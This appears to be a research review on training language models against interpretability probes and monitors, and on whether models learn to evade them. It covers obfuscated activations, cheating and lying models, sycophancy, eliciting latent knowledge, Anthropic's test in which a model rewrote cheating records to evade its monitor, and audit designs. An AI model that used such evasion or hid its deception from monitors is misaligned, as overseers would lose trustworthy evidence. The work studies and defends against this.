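*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares training against a detector to natural selection. Training for ability keeps producing new bad behaviours, and the detector removes only the ones it catches, so the ones it misses accumulate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives the example of a developer who wants a hiring system that ignores race, and so punishes a model for using the concept. The model could keep using it by moving it to another direction in its activations or spreading it across several.

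The argument rests on four premises, and the experiments bear on each of them.

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector misses some bad behaviour | One of Cundy and Gleave's lie detectors missed 43% of lies, another 5% |
| Training against it rewards evasion as well as improvement | Libon and colleagues saw evasion with frozen probes and much better behaviour with updated ones |
| Training ruins the detector | In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness tests, the original probe got much worse with gradients through it, but only slightly worse with its score as reward |
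| Afterwards, no similar tool can audit the model | Refitted linear probes still worked almost as well as before, even after 400 updates with gradients through the probe |

These results narrow the objection but don't refute it. In every experiment, the researchers knew which behaviour to look for and had labelled examples, so they could refit a probe and count the bad answers. The objection matters most for behaviour that developers have not yet identified and so have no labelled examples of.

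### Nanda's case for the research

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to the critics in a personal capacity in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda points out that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want. Developers already accept this for a model's behaviour, so Nanda argues that whether to accept it for internals should depend on evidence. Internals may also capture goals that are hard to specify through behaviour, such as acting well for the right reason and not just because the model has recognised a test.

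Nanda also describes when an imperfect probe might be enough. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss, so the probe has to be very robust if the model can succeed at its task only by evading it. If the model has an acceptable alternative, evading the probe only has to be harder than learning that alternative. In the Countdown game, honest play was such an alternative because it could also earn the full reward.

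Nanda worries more about regularly retrained probes than frozen ones, because a new probe may still work after a frozen one fails, whereas repeated retraining pushes the model towards activations that no such probe can read. One commenter objected that the model may instead keep moving a concept from one linear direction to another. The evidence is mixed. Frequently retraining the probe produced a nonlinear encoding in Fel and colleagues' toy network, but left harmfulness linearly readable in Libon and colleagues' short language-model runs.

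Nanda also doubts that developers have a working interpretability test to protect. In February 2026, Nanda trusted no existing lie detector and considered the interpretability results in Anthropic's system cards experimental. Losing such tools would do little harm now, but the harm would grow as the tools improve.

Another commenter worried that if a method seems to stop cheating, companies may use it unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation. Nanda replied that other researchers could easily test for obfuscation, but would also need to show that the broken tool had been useful. Nanda also thought that the difficulty of changing frontier training systems would delay adoption, while a commenter estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days.

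### Byrnes's separation of beliefs and desires

Byrnes thinks training language models on interpretability signals is almost certainly a bad idea unless the tools become robust to deliberate evasion, which Byrnes considers unlikely. But Byrnes argues that a different, brain-like design could avoid the most obvious failure. People can feel distress when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to a belief, much as a probe responds to an activation.

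Byrnes explains this by a separation between beliefs and desires. In a simplified version, a vector b represents the beliefs involved in a plan, and the plan's desirability is

v·b

where v holds the learned desires. Prediction errors change the beliefs and rewards change v. A monitor can read b and influence the reward, but the reward does not directly change b, so training creates no gradient that makes the monitor less accurate.

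Byrnes later added that the separation only prevents rewards from directly creating deceptive plans that evade the monitor. If the system already has such a plan, rewards will make the system use it more often. They can also reinforce a plan that only partly evades the monitor, leading to full evasion in small steps.

In ordinary language models, the same weights hold the model's knowledge and determine its choices. In the Countdown experiment, the original probe lost some accuracy even when no gradient passed through it. One commenter suggested gradient routing, which limits each training signal to chosen weights, but it is unclear whether a language model has weights that hold only desires.

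A related argument is that the danger depends on how shallow the monitor is. A model can easily change a feature that a linear probe reads, but hiding something its own reasoning depends on might make it less capable. A commenter similarly argued that compassion is robust because understanding other people's feelings is useful. Byrnes replied that usefulness preserves the understanding but not the monitor's access to it. Someone can know that another person is angry without having the usual emotional reaction. RECAP's results support this concern, since altering the readable activation barely changed the model's behaviour.

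### How often training finds an evasive answer

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) goes further than Nanda and argues that alignment will probably require training on interpretability signals. Rewarding good outputs doesn't control how a model produces them, and a deceptive model can produce good outputs too.

The post answers the evasion argument with a numerical example. Suppose a model writes 40 answers, of which 20 cheat, and a probe flags 19 of the cheating answers and none of the honest ones. Reinforcement learning then favours the 21 unflagged answers, 20 of which are honest, so honesty grows much faster than evasion. If training instead passes gradients through the probe, the easiest way to lower the probe's score is to shift the activations slightly, so the post predicts that this method will fail.

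The calculation assumes that honest answers earn as much as undetected cheating. If cheating always succeeds but an honest answer solves the task only one time in twenty, one honest answer and one undetected cheating answer earn the full reward. Cundy and Gleave's experiments were even less favourable, because an undetected lie earned more than the truth.

The post ranks four designs from most to least risky: gradients through the probe, the probe's score as a reward, a reward from a frozen reader, and Byrnes's separation. Fel and colleagues' harmfulness results support ranking gradients through the probe as the riskiest, but the two kinds of reward preserved the original probe equally well. The post concedes that its argument would probably fail for a superintelligent model that reasons about how to defeat the probe.

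### Interpretability as a held-out test

The critics' main answer is that developers need a test that training has never influenced. A commenter on Nanda's post explained that internals are especially valuable for this because they can be checked when other evidence looks fine. If a model only appears to behave well, developers may find the problem in its chain of thought or, if that looks innocent too, in its activations. If they have trained against the activations, they have no earlier stage left to check.

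A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* proposed a simple model of what such a test is worth. Suppose a newly trained model is misaligned and detectable with probability c, misaligned and undetectable with probability u, and otherwise aligned. A developer who discards every model that fails the test and trains a new one will end up with a misaligned model with probability

u/(1 − c)

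If c is 0.3 and u is 0.1, this probability is about 14%. Now suppose the developer trains against the detector, which makes a share f of the detectable models undetectable and the rest aligned. The probability of misalignment is then u + fc, which is lower than the first probability only when f is less than u/(1 − c). In the example, training against the detector is better only if fewer than about one in seven of the detectable models become undetectable.

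This calculation favours discarding models because it ignores the cost of training new ones and assumes each attempt has the same independent chance of success. The post's author also objected that a real model has many tendencies and may behave well in some situations and badly in others.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a narrower rule than Mowshowitz's. He says developers should keep at least one measure of alignment that they never train on, and should not train on anything remotely similar to it. They could still train on other measures, possibly including ones based on a model's internal states.

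It is hard to decide which monitors count as similar. Training against one monitor may also break another, or both may miss the same behaviour. Fel and colleagues trained a model through a probe at one layer, and this also damaged the original probes at many other layers, so a probe at a neighbouring layer would not have been a safe backup.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* suggests another safeguard, in which developers evaluate the model from before the interpretability training and trust the later version no more than the earlier one. This avoids relying on a compromised test, but would not reveal problems that arise later in training.

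### Whether the objection applies to readability supervision

Readability supervision rewards a model when the detector is right, so evading the detector raises the loss. A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed a version that recomputes the probe at each update from the model's activations on honest and deceptive text. Training would reward the probe's accuracy, with gradients passing through the probe's construction. Moving the concept to a new direction would not evade the probe, because the recomputed probe would use the new direction. The commenter acknowledged that a nonlinear encoding could still defeat a linear probe.

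Part of the objection still applies. The probe used in training is not independent evidence about the model, and wrong labels can turn readability supervision into training for obfuscation. Suppose labellers recognise a certain kind of lie only 20% of the time, but a head trained on other lies gives these lies a 0.9 probability of being deceptive. The head's average cross-entropy on them is 1.86 nats, and would fall to its minimum of 0.50 nats if the head gave a probability of 0.2. Because the gradient also reaches the model, training can change the activations until these lies look mostly honest and the monitor misses the same lies as the labellers.

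The loss covers only the situations in the training data, so a model with a reason to conceal something could keep its lies readable in those situations, if it recognised them, and hide its lies elsewhere. The attempt to make Llama 3.1 8B lie detectably shows that readability can differ between training situations and others even when the model has no reason to conceal anything.

A developer can also give the model an incentive to hide behaviour from the heads by penalising what they flag while the task still rewards it. The model would then get more reward if the heads read its activations wrongly, and this incentive could outweigh the head loss. RECAP does not test this, because its models had no incentive to hide which words a text contained.

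### What Anthropic says about its training

In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that it does not train against monitors of activations or chains of thought, with two exceptions that concern only chains of thought. Filters that could read chains of thought selected some of the fine-tuning data, which came from earlier models. A technical error also let the code that computes rewards see chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

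The company's approach, which resembles Kokotajlo's rule, is to treat training monitors, audits and deployment monitors as a held-out test. When one of them finds a problem, staff look for the cause and recreate the problem in a separate evaluation, which they use to develop a fix. For example, when the model refused too many requests about AI safety research, they traced the refusals to an imbalance in other safety data. They corrected the imbalance without training on any AI safety research requests.

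Anthropic also tested how easily its training monitor could be evaded by having Mythos Preview rewrite records of cheating that the monitor had reliably caught. After one attempt, every type of cheating still triggered a severe warning. When the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the types no longer triggered one. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against the monitor. The monitor's reliability therefore depends partly on Anthropic keeping to that policy.

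Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents matter because training against chains of thought or interpretability tools destroys much of their value as evidence. Redwood welcomes Anthropic's openness about its mistakes.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, warns that even without accidents, developers will select for obfuscation if they use monitoring results for anything beyond a last-resort alarm. Staff who try several fixes and keep the one that stops the monitor's alarms also select for obfuscation. The pressure is weaker than that from gradient descent, because staff make far fewer choices than gradient descent makes updates.

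### Goodfire's plan and its commercial interest

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes using interpretability to choose what a model learns from each training example. For instance, a developer could have a model learn the mathematics, but not the pirate speech, from a text that solves mathematics problems in pirate speech. The essay accepts that simply deleting the direction for pirate speech and naively training through a probe both fail, but it argues that other methods, such as rewards from a frozen reader, have withstood substantial training.

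The company answers the test-set objection by proposing to use some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. It calls this solution hypothetical and says the approach would need extensive testing before being used on a frontier model. The essay also notes that tools built on the same assumptions may fail together.

*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) replied that choosing what a model learns would be safe only if developers could correctly interpret every part of each update. Otherwise, it argued, training pressure would move to the parts they don't understand.

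Goodfire has a financial interest in the outcome. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, advertises Silico as a platform for "intentional model design". The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives the price as $1,000 a month.

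Some critics expect Goodfire to sell its methods to frontier AI companies, which could then damage the tools they need for auditing. Nanda, whom Goodfire thanks for comments on its essay, considers this a poor business plan because there are only about five such customers and they could develop the methods themselves. He thinks companies that fine-tune open models are a more likely market.

Goodfire's researchers produced much of the favourable evidence, including the Countdown experiments and Prasad and colleagues' work on hallucinations. They also published evidence against some uses of probes, such as the damage from passing gradients through the probe and the refusals of harmless requests. But the finding that a probe's score can serve as a reward without ruining the probe rests largely on Goodfire's own experiments. Wehner and Fritz's preference training with probe labels offers some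 outside support, but only from one small model.

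## Proposals for keeping a co-trained monitor honest

A probe that takes part in a model's training can mislead developers in four ways. The probe and the model can develop a code that only they share. The probe can exploit a shortcut in the labels, such as always outputting "absent" for rare words, or become inaccurate as the model's activations change. It can also learn to predict what the people who labelled the training data would believe, even when the model represents something different. A newly fitted probe can expose the first three problems but not the fourth, because it can learn the same thing from the same labels.

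### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this last failure with a thought experiment. An AI system protects a diamond in a vault. Its main part, the predictor, takes a camera recording and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to human judges. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it without representing the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

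The developers therefore add a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" A probe is a very simple reporter. The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter fit those cases perfectly. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video. If a plan fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports it safe.

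Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong, always because the same trick fooled the labellers. A direct translator that gives the true answer the same probability in every case achieves its lowest average cross-entropy, 0.098 nats, when that probability is 0.98. A human simulator can also predict the mistakes, so its cross-entropy can approach zero.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a causal diagram in which the reward can depend only on what the developers observe, and they call an answer honest if the model considers it the most probable one. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally in all circumstances imitates the evaluator. Even if feedback during training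 is perfect, a method that has no preference among equally capable models may still produce one that imitates the evaluator, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often training would produce an imitator. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals, because those can select one of two models that behave identically. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and the developers represent the world with the same variables. This excludes the case that worries Christiano and colleagues most, a predictor whose concepts don't match human ones.

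### Why regularizers did not settle the matter

The two reporters give the same answers in training, so Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty on how a reporter computes its answers. For each penalty they considered, they then tried to describe a possible predictor for which it would still select the human simulator.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
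|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning | Translation gets more complex as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size |
| Computation time | A direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | If the human reasoning is easy enough, simulating it has a fixed cost, while translation gets slower for larger predictors |
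| Reading values that the predictor computes late | The fate of the diamond comes before the finished video | It may be clear early on that people will believe the diamond is safe |
| Working with many different predictors | Translation depends on the details of one predictor | A human simulator can check for its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across inputs | A human simulator treats each input separately | A reporter can learn to look consistent on the checks that people can apply |

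In the counterexample about early answers, a thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has worked out the tampering, the theft is still undecided, but people are already certain to believe the diamond is safe. A reporter under pressure to answer early therefore does best by reporting what people will believe.

Another proposal, discussed in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Different events can produce the same video, and a direct translator's answers would vary with the events. But a human simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose among the events that fit the video, so its answers would vary without being any more accurate.

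None of the penalties works for every possible predictor, but Christiano and colleagues think they reduce the cases in which training would select the human simulator. They also think it quite possible that some consistency check would make answering honestly the easiest option. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

Limiting a probe to a weighted sum is an extreme complexity penalty, and a weighted sum is far too simple to simulate a person. But the language model may already represent what a person would think, since it learned to predict text that people wrote. A linear probe would then only have to read that feature. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that judges whether code is correct, with labels from a human engineer. If the training examples contain only obvious bugs, a probe for "this code is correct" and a probe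 for "the engineer will approve this code" both have an AUROC of 1.0. On bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, the approval probe would score buggy and correct code similarly, so its AUROC would be about 0.5.

### Targets and probes from outside the training loop

Developers can avoid the labellers' mistakes by using targets that nobody has to judge. RECAP uses words that a program can look up in the text. In the terms of Friedl and colleagues, these are facts that developers can observe, so training can reward the right answer directly. Developers can't observe a hidden motive in this way, but they can stage situations where they know the truth, as in the Countdown game. The probe could then learn a feature of staged situations, as may have happened when Llama 3.1 8B learned to lie detectably in role-play.

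External targets don't prevent private codes or shortcuts, so developers also need fresh probes, preferably from people outside the training team. The outside team would choose its own labelled texts, fit fresh probes to the trained model and test them on texts that neither team had used. In RECAP's first run with 512 words, only a fresh probe showed that nothing had become decodable. The outside team also needs a control model trained without readability supervision, because fresh probes can decode some content even from such a model.

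Dingeto fitted new, independent probes but had also trained the models, so the audit was not independent. Fel and colleagues came closest to an outside audit when they repeated the experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* and found that the original probe had failed, which the first team had not measured. An outside team that uses the same kind of labeller will still miss whatever those labellers miss.

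An option that takes less compute is to fit several probes before training and use only some of them in training. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to different samples of the same data. The average cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors was only 0.25, which they took as evidence that the probes were unlikely to fail together. But unrelated directions in a thousand-dimensional space typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.03, so the probes still had a good deal in common.

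This overlap limits how independent a held-out probe can be. Suppose all the weight vectors have length 1 and training lowers one probe's score by moving activations a distance of 1 against its weights. The score of a held-out probe then falls by 0.25. If training instead uses the average of ten such probes, the most efficient direction is their sum, which has a length of

√(10 + 90 × 0.25) = 5.7

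The same movement along this direction lowers the held-out probe's score by 10 × 0.25/5.7, or 0.44, so training against more probes lowers that score further. In the toxicity experiment, held-out probes did about equally well after training against one probe or ten, and the difference was too small to test this calculation.

How developers combine the training probes may also matter. With ten probes, Wehner and Fritz got the lowest toxicity by using one probe at a time and switching on a fixed schedule. Averaged over four penalty strengths, toxicity was 35% with this schedule, compared with 39% both when they averaged the probes and when they picked one at random for each batch. The experiment was small, so these differences could be noise.

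Held-out data protect against a different failure, in which the probe works only on the kind of example it was trained on. The role-play experiment with Llama 3.1 8B showed that the test has to include other kinds of deception, not just examples held out from the same dataset.

### Following the model, or reading a fixed one

Periodic refitting keeps a probe up to date as the model changes. In the harmfulness experiments, it also determined whether the model learned to evade the probe or to behave better. But Libon and colleagues refitted their probes on the same labelled answers each time. If training leads a model to write a new kind of harmful text, the refitted probe will have had no examples of it to learn from. Their nonlinear probes also adapted only partly to the model's changes, because refitting updated the final weights but not the nonlinear features.

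Developers also have to choose how often to refit. In the bird experiments of Fel and colleagues, the right interval depended on how fast the model could rebuild its encoding of the background, which depended on the learning rate and on how much the penalty had raised the task loss. Each new direction raised the task loss again, which restarted the rebuilding. A developer could check whether the classifier's dependence on the background grows back between updates, and shorten the interval if it does.

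When a monitor scores text using a frozen copy of the starting model, training does not change how the monitor represents that text. Prasad and colleagues, whose hallucination probes remained useful after such training, suggest that in their task, learning to correct claims was easier than learning to fool the probes. However, the frozen copy interprets text as the starting model would, so it may not represent new facts or new ways to deceive that the trained model learns. A deployed monitor that needed the copy would also double the number of parameters the company has to keep in memory.

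Blocking gradients through the probe removes the direct incentive to change activations without changing the text, and the original harmfulness probe largely kept working when this was done. The model can still produce text that evades the probe, and its activations can still drift, so developers have to keep testing the original probe.

Nonlinear probes can detect a concept that no longer changes the average activation, as they did in the bird classifier after LEACE. But during training, models evaded a nonlinear probe with fixed weights, just as they evaded fixed linear ones. A flexible probe may also compute the concept from other information in the activation, so its success alone does not show that the model uses the concept. Fitting the same probe to a control model gives a baseline for how well it can do this.

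### Checking behaviour separately

The safeguards so far all concern what a probe can read, but a developer also has to check what the model does by testing it on new prompts with a judge that doesn't use the probe. In Libon and colleagues' work with fixed probes, the training curve alone would have looked like complete success. The judge also has to sort answers into categories, so that gibberish isn't counted as a refusal.

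Behavioural tests have the opposite weakness from probes because they measure only outputs. Wehner and Fritz could count toxic responses, but they couldn't tell whether preference training had removed the toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the text. When people can't judge an answer, a behavioural test can't distinguish an honest monitor from a human simulator.

### Penalising reliance on a concept

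Another approach penalises only a concept's influence on the model's decision and leaves the concept itself in place. Fel and colleagues call this influence reliance, as distinct from expression, the presence of the concept in activations or output. For example, a model that screens job applications is allowed to represent the applicant's gender as long as its score does not depend on gender. An outside judge can see that an application mentions gender but can't see whether the score depends on it, so the penalty has to use the model's own computation.

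To compute the penalty, the developer chooses a layer and treats everything above it as a function s(h) that turns the activation h into a decision score. If v is a direction of length 1 for the concept, the simplest penalty is

(∇s(h)·v)²

where ∇s(h) is the slope of the score. This is the penalty called Gradient in the bird experiments. The formula for Gradient × Input also contains the activation's own coordinate along v:

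((∇s(h)·v)(h·v))²

Suppose h has two coordinates, one for agreement with the user and one for accuracy, and a model scores replies by

s = 0.8 × agreement + 0.6 × accuracy

A flattering reply with activations (2, 1) scores 2.2 and a correct reply with activations (0, 3) scores 1.8, so the model ranks the flattering reply higher. The gradient penalty is 0.8² = 0.64 for both replies. Training can remove this penalty by lowering the weight on agreement to zero. The scores then become 0.6 and 1.8, so the model ranks the correct reply higher. The activations don't change, so a probe for agreement still works. A probe penalty would instead have pushed down the flattering reply's first coordinate.

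Under Gradient × Input, the flattering reply has a penalty of 1.6², or 2.56, and the correct reply has none. Training can remove this penalty by lowering the weight on agreement or by shrinking the coordinate itself. In one of the bird classifiers, shrinking the coordinate partly erased the background, so a reliance penalty does not automatically protect the monitor.

### The sycophancy experiment

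The largest test of a reliance penalty on language models concerned sycophancy. Blank and colleagues had found that DPO made the model OLMo 3 more sycophantic, even though the DPO training data contained almost no sycophantic replies. Most of the preferred replies came from Qwen3-32B and most of the rejected ones from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the smaller one. The suspected explanation is that DPO teaches a model every consistent difference between the two sources, including differences that can't be seen in any single reply.

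Fel and colleagues first looked for the cause of the sycophancy in the data. A language model judge labelled less than 1% of the replies sycophantic, and more of these were rejected replies than preferred ones. Removing the 30,000 pairs that most strongly activated a sycophancy direction reduced the behaviour only slightly. The words that activated this direction looked much like those that activated random directions.

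They then applied the Gradient × Input penalty during DPO, along a difference-of-means direction taken from the model before DPO. This kept sycophancy near its earlier level while preserving the benchmark gains. Suitable penalty weights were similar across the models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, falling between 0.1 and 1.

Versions of the penalty that replaced the sycophancy coordinate with one from another example, or added noise to it, failed to separate sycophancy from the gains in ability. Fel and colleagues suspect that the Gradient × Input penalty worked because it changed the direction of the training updates strongly enough, but they have not shown this. The result is therefore stronger evidence for this particular penalty than for reliance penalties in general.

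The original sycophancy direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, which means the share of pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from 1.9% to 6.9%. A refitted linear probe still made no mistakes, so a developer would do better with a new probe. Part of the drop might have happened under DPO even without the penalty.

### Finding the concept to penalise

A reliance penalty needs a direction, so the developer has to know which concept to penalise. Fel and colleagues tried to automate this choice for chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did, so a classifier could succeed by detecting the drain.

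The team split the image model's activations into thousands of features and asked a language model which of them marked something other than the disease. The language model had no labels for drains, but the features it chose included ones for drains, electrode leads and text printed on the image. Ordinary training gave 33.3% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain, and training on balanced data gave 56.0%. Training with several penalties based on the language model's choices matched or exceeded the result from balanced data.

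The test set had only 25 patients per combination, so an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The team also kept the image model's weights fixed and trained only the final classifier. The activations could not change, so this experiment doesn't test whether the penalty harms a monitor.

### A worked audit

Suppose a company trains a sales assistant using a deception probe's output as a penalty. Auditors set aside a test set of 250 deceptive and 250 honest replies and run it through every version of the model. They fit new probes on other labelled replies. They also ask each version 400 new customer questions and check the answers against the company's records. To measure how much the probe deteriorates through ordinary drift, they use a control model trained on the same data without the penalty.

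The table gives the figures for the starting model and the control, followed by six possible results for the penalised model. The first three columns are AUROCs.

| Original probe | Linear refit | Nonlinear refit | Deceptive answers | What the auditors can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 30% | Starting model |
| 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 29% | Control |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 5% | Behaviour has improved, and the probe lost no more than in the control |
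| 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 5% | Behaviour has improved, but the company needs a new probe |
| 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 29% | Obfuscation through a new linear encoding |
| 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 29% | Obfuscation through a nonlinear encoding |
| 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 29% | Deception continues, and no tested probe detects it at this layer |
| 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 5% | Behaviour has improved, but the concept may be gone or may have an untested encoding |

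Two of the results have the same three probe scores (0.62, 0.94 and 0.95), but training succeeded in one and failed in the other. Only the share of deceptive answers distinguishes them. That share, however, can fall to 5% whether the probe works, is broken, or there is no usable probe.

If deception continues and every probe at the layer fails, the auditors should try other layers, because a later layer may turn the information back into a readable form. They should also check whether the model now represents false claims about the products as true. If it does, it would give false answers without representing them as deceptive, so a deception probe would have nothing to detect.

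With 250 replies of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.014 near 0.90 and 0.026 near 0.5. The difference between 0.90 and 0.91 is therefore not evidence that the penalty did damage, and 0.54 is consistent with guessing. The standard error of the share of deceptive answers is about 2 percentage points at 30% and 1 point at 5%. Good AUROCs do not show that the old threshold still works, so the auditors would also have to measure false alarms.

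Even the best result in the table can hide a problem with the labels. Suppose another 6% of the assistant's answers deceive customers in ways the company's records don't show. If training doesn't change these answers, the true rate falls from 36% to 11%, while the auditors measure a fall from 30% to 5%. These answers are labelled honest, so all three AUROCs can remain high. To catch this, the auditors need some cases where they know the truth from another source, such as errors they have planted in the product database.

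### Where the safeguards conflict

Developers can't apply every safeguard at once, because one can weaken another. Frequent refitting stops a model from evading the monitor along a new linear direction, but in the toy network of Fel and colleagues it favoured a nonlinear code that linear probes missed. A developer who refits often therefore has a greater need for a nonlinear test. Adding the nonlinear probe to the training would prevent that form of evasion too, but auditors could no longer use it as an independent check.

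Reliance penalties conflict with two other safeguards, frozen readers and gradient blocking. The penalties depend on how the trained model's own decision changes with its activations, so a frozen reader can't compute them. Blocking the gradient through that computation would remove the training signal. A developer can instead block just the part of the gradient that passes through the activation's own coordinate, which discourages erasure but still lets training change the model's internals directly.

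Held-out tests lose their independence when developers act on the results. If a team keeps adjusting its training until the held-out probe gives good results, the probe has become part of the selection process, and Kokotajlo's rule would require another measure that the team has never used this way.

The safeguards also draw on the same limited supply of labelled examples. Wehner and Fritz used a different set of 500 responses for each probe, so ten training probes and two held-out ones required 6,000 responses, not counting any needed for refitting or final testing. An automatic classifier can easily label that many toxic comments. Verified examples of a model deceiving its developers are much scarcer, and any used in training can't be used in the audit.
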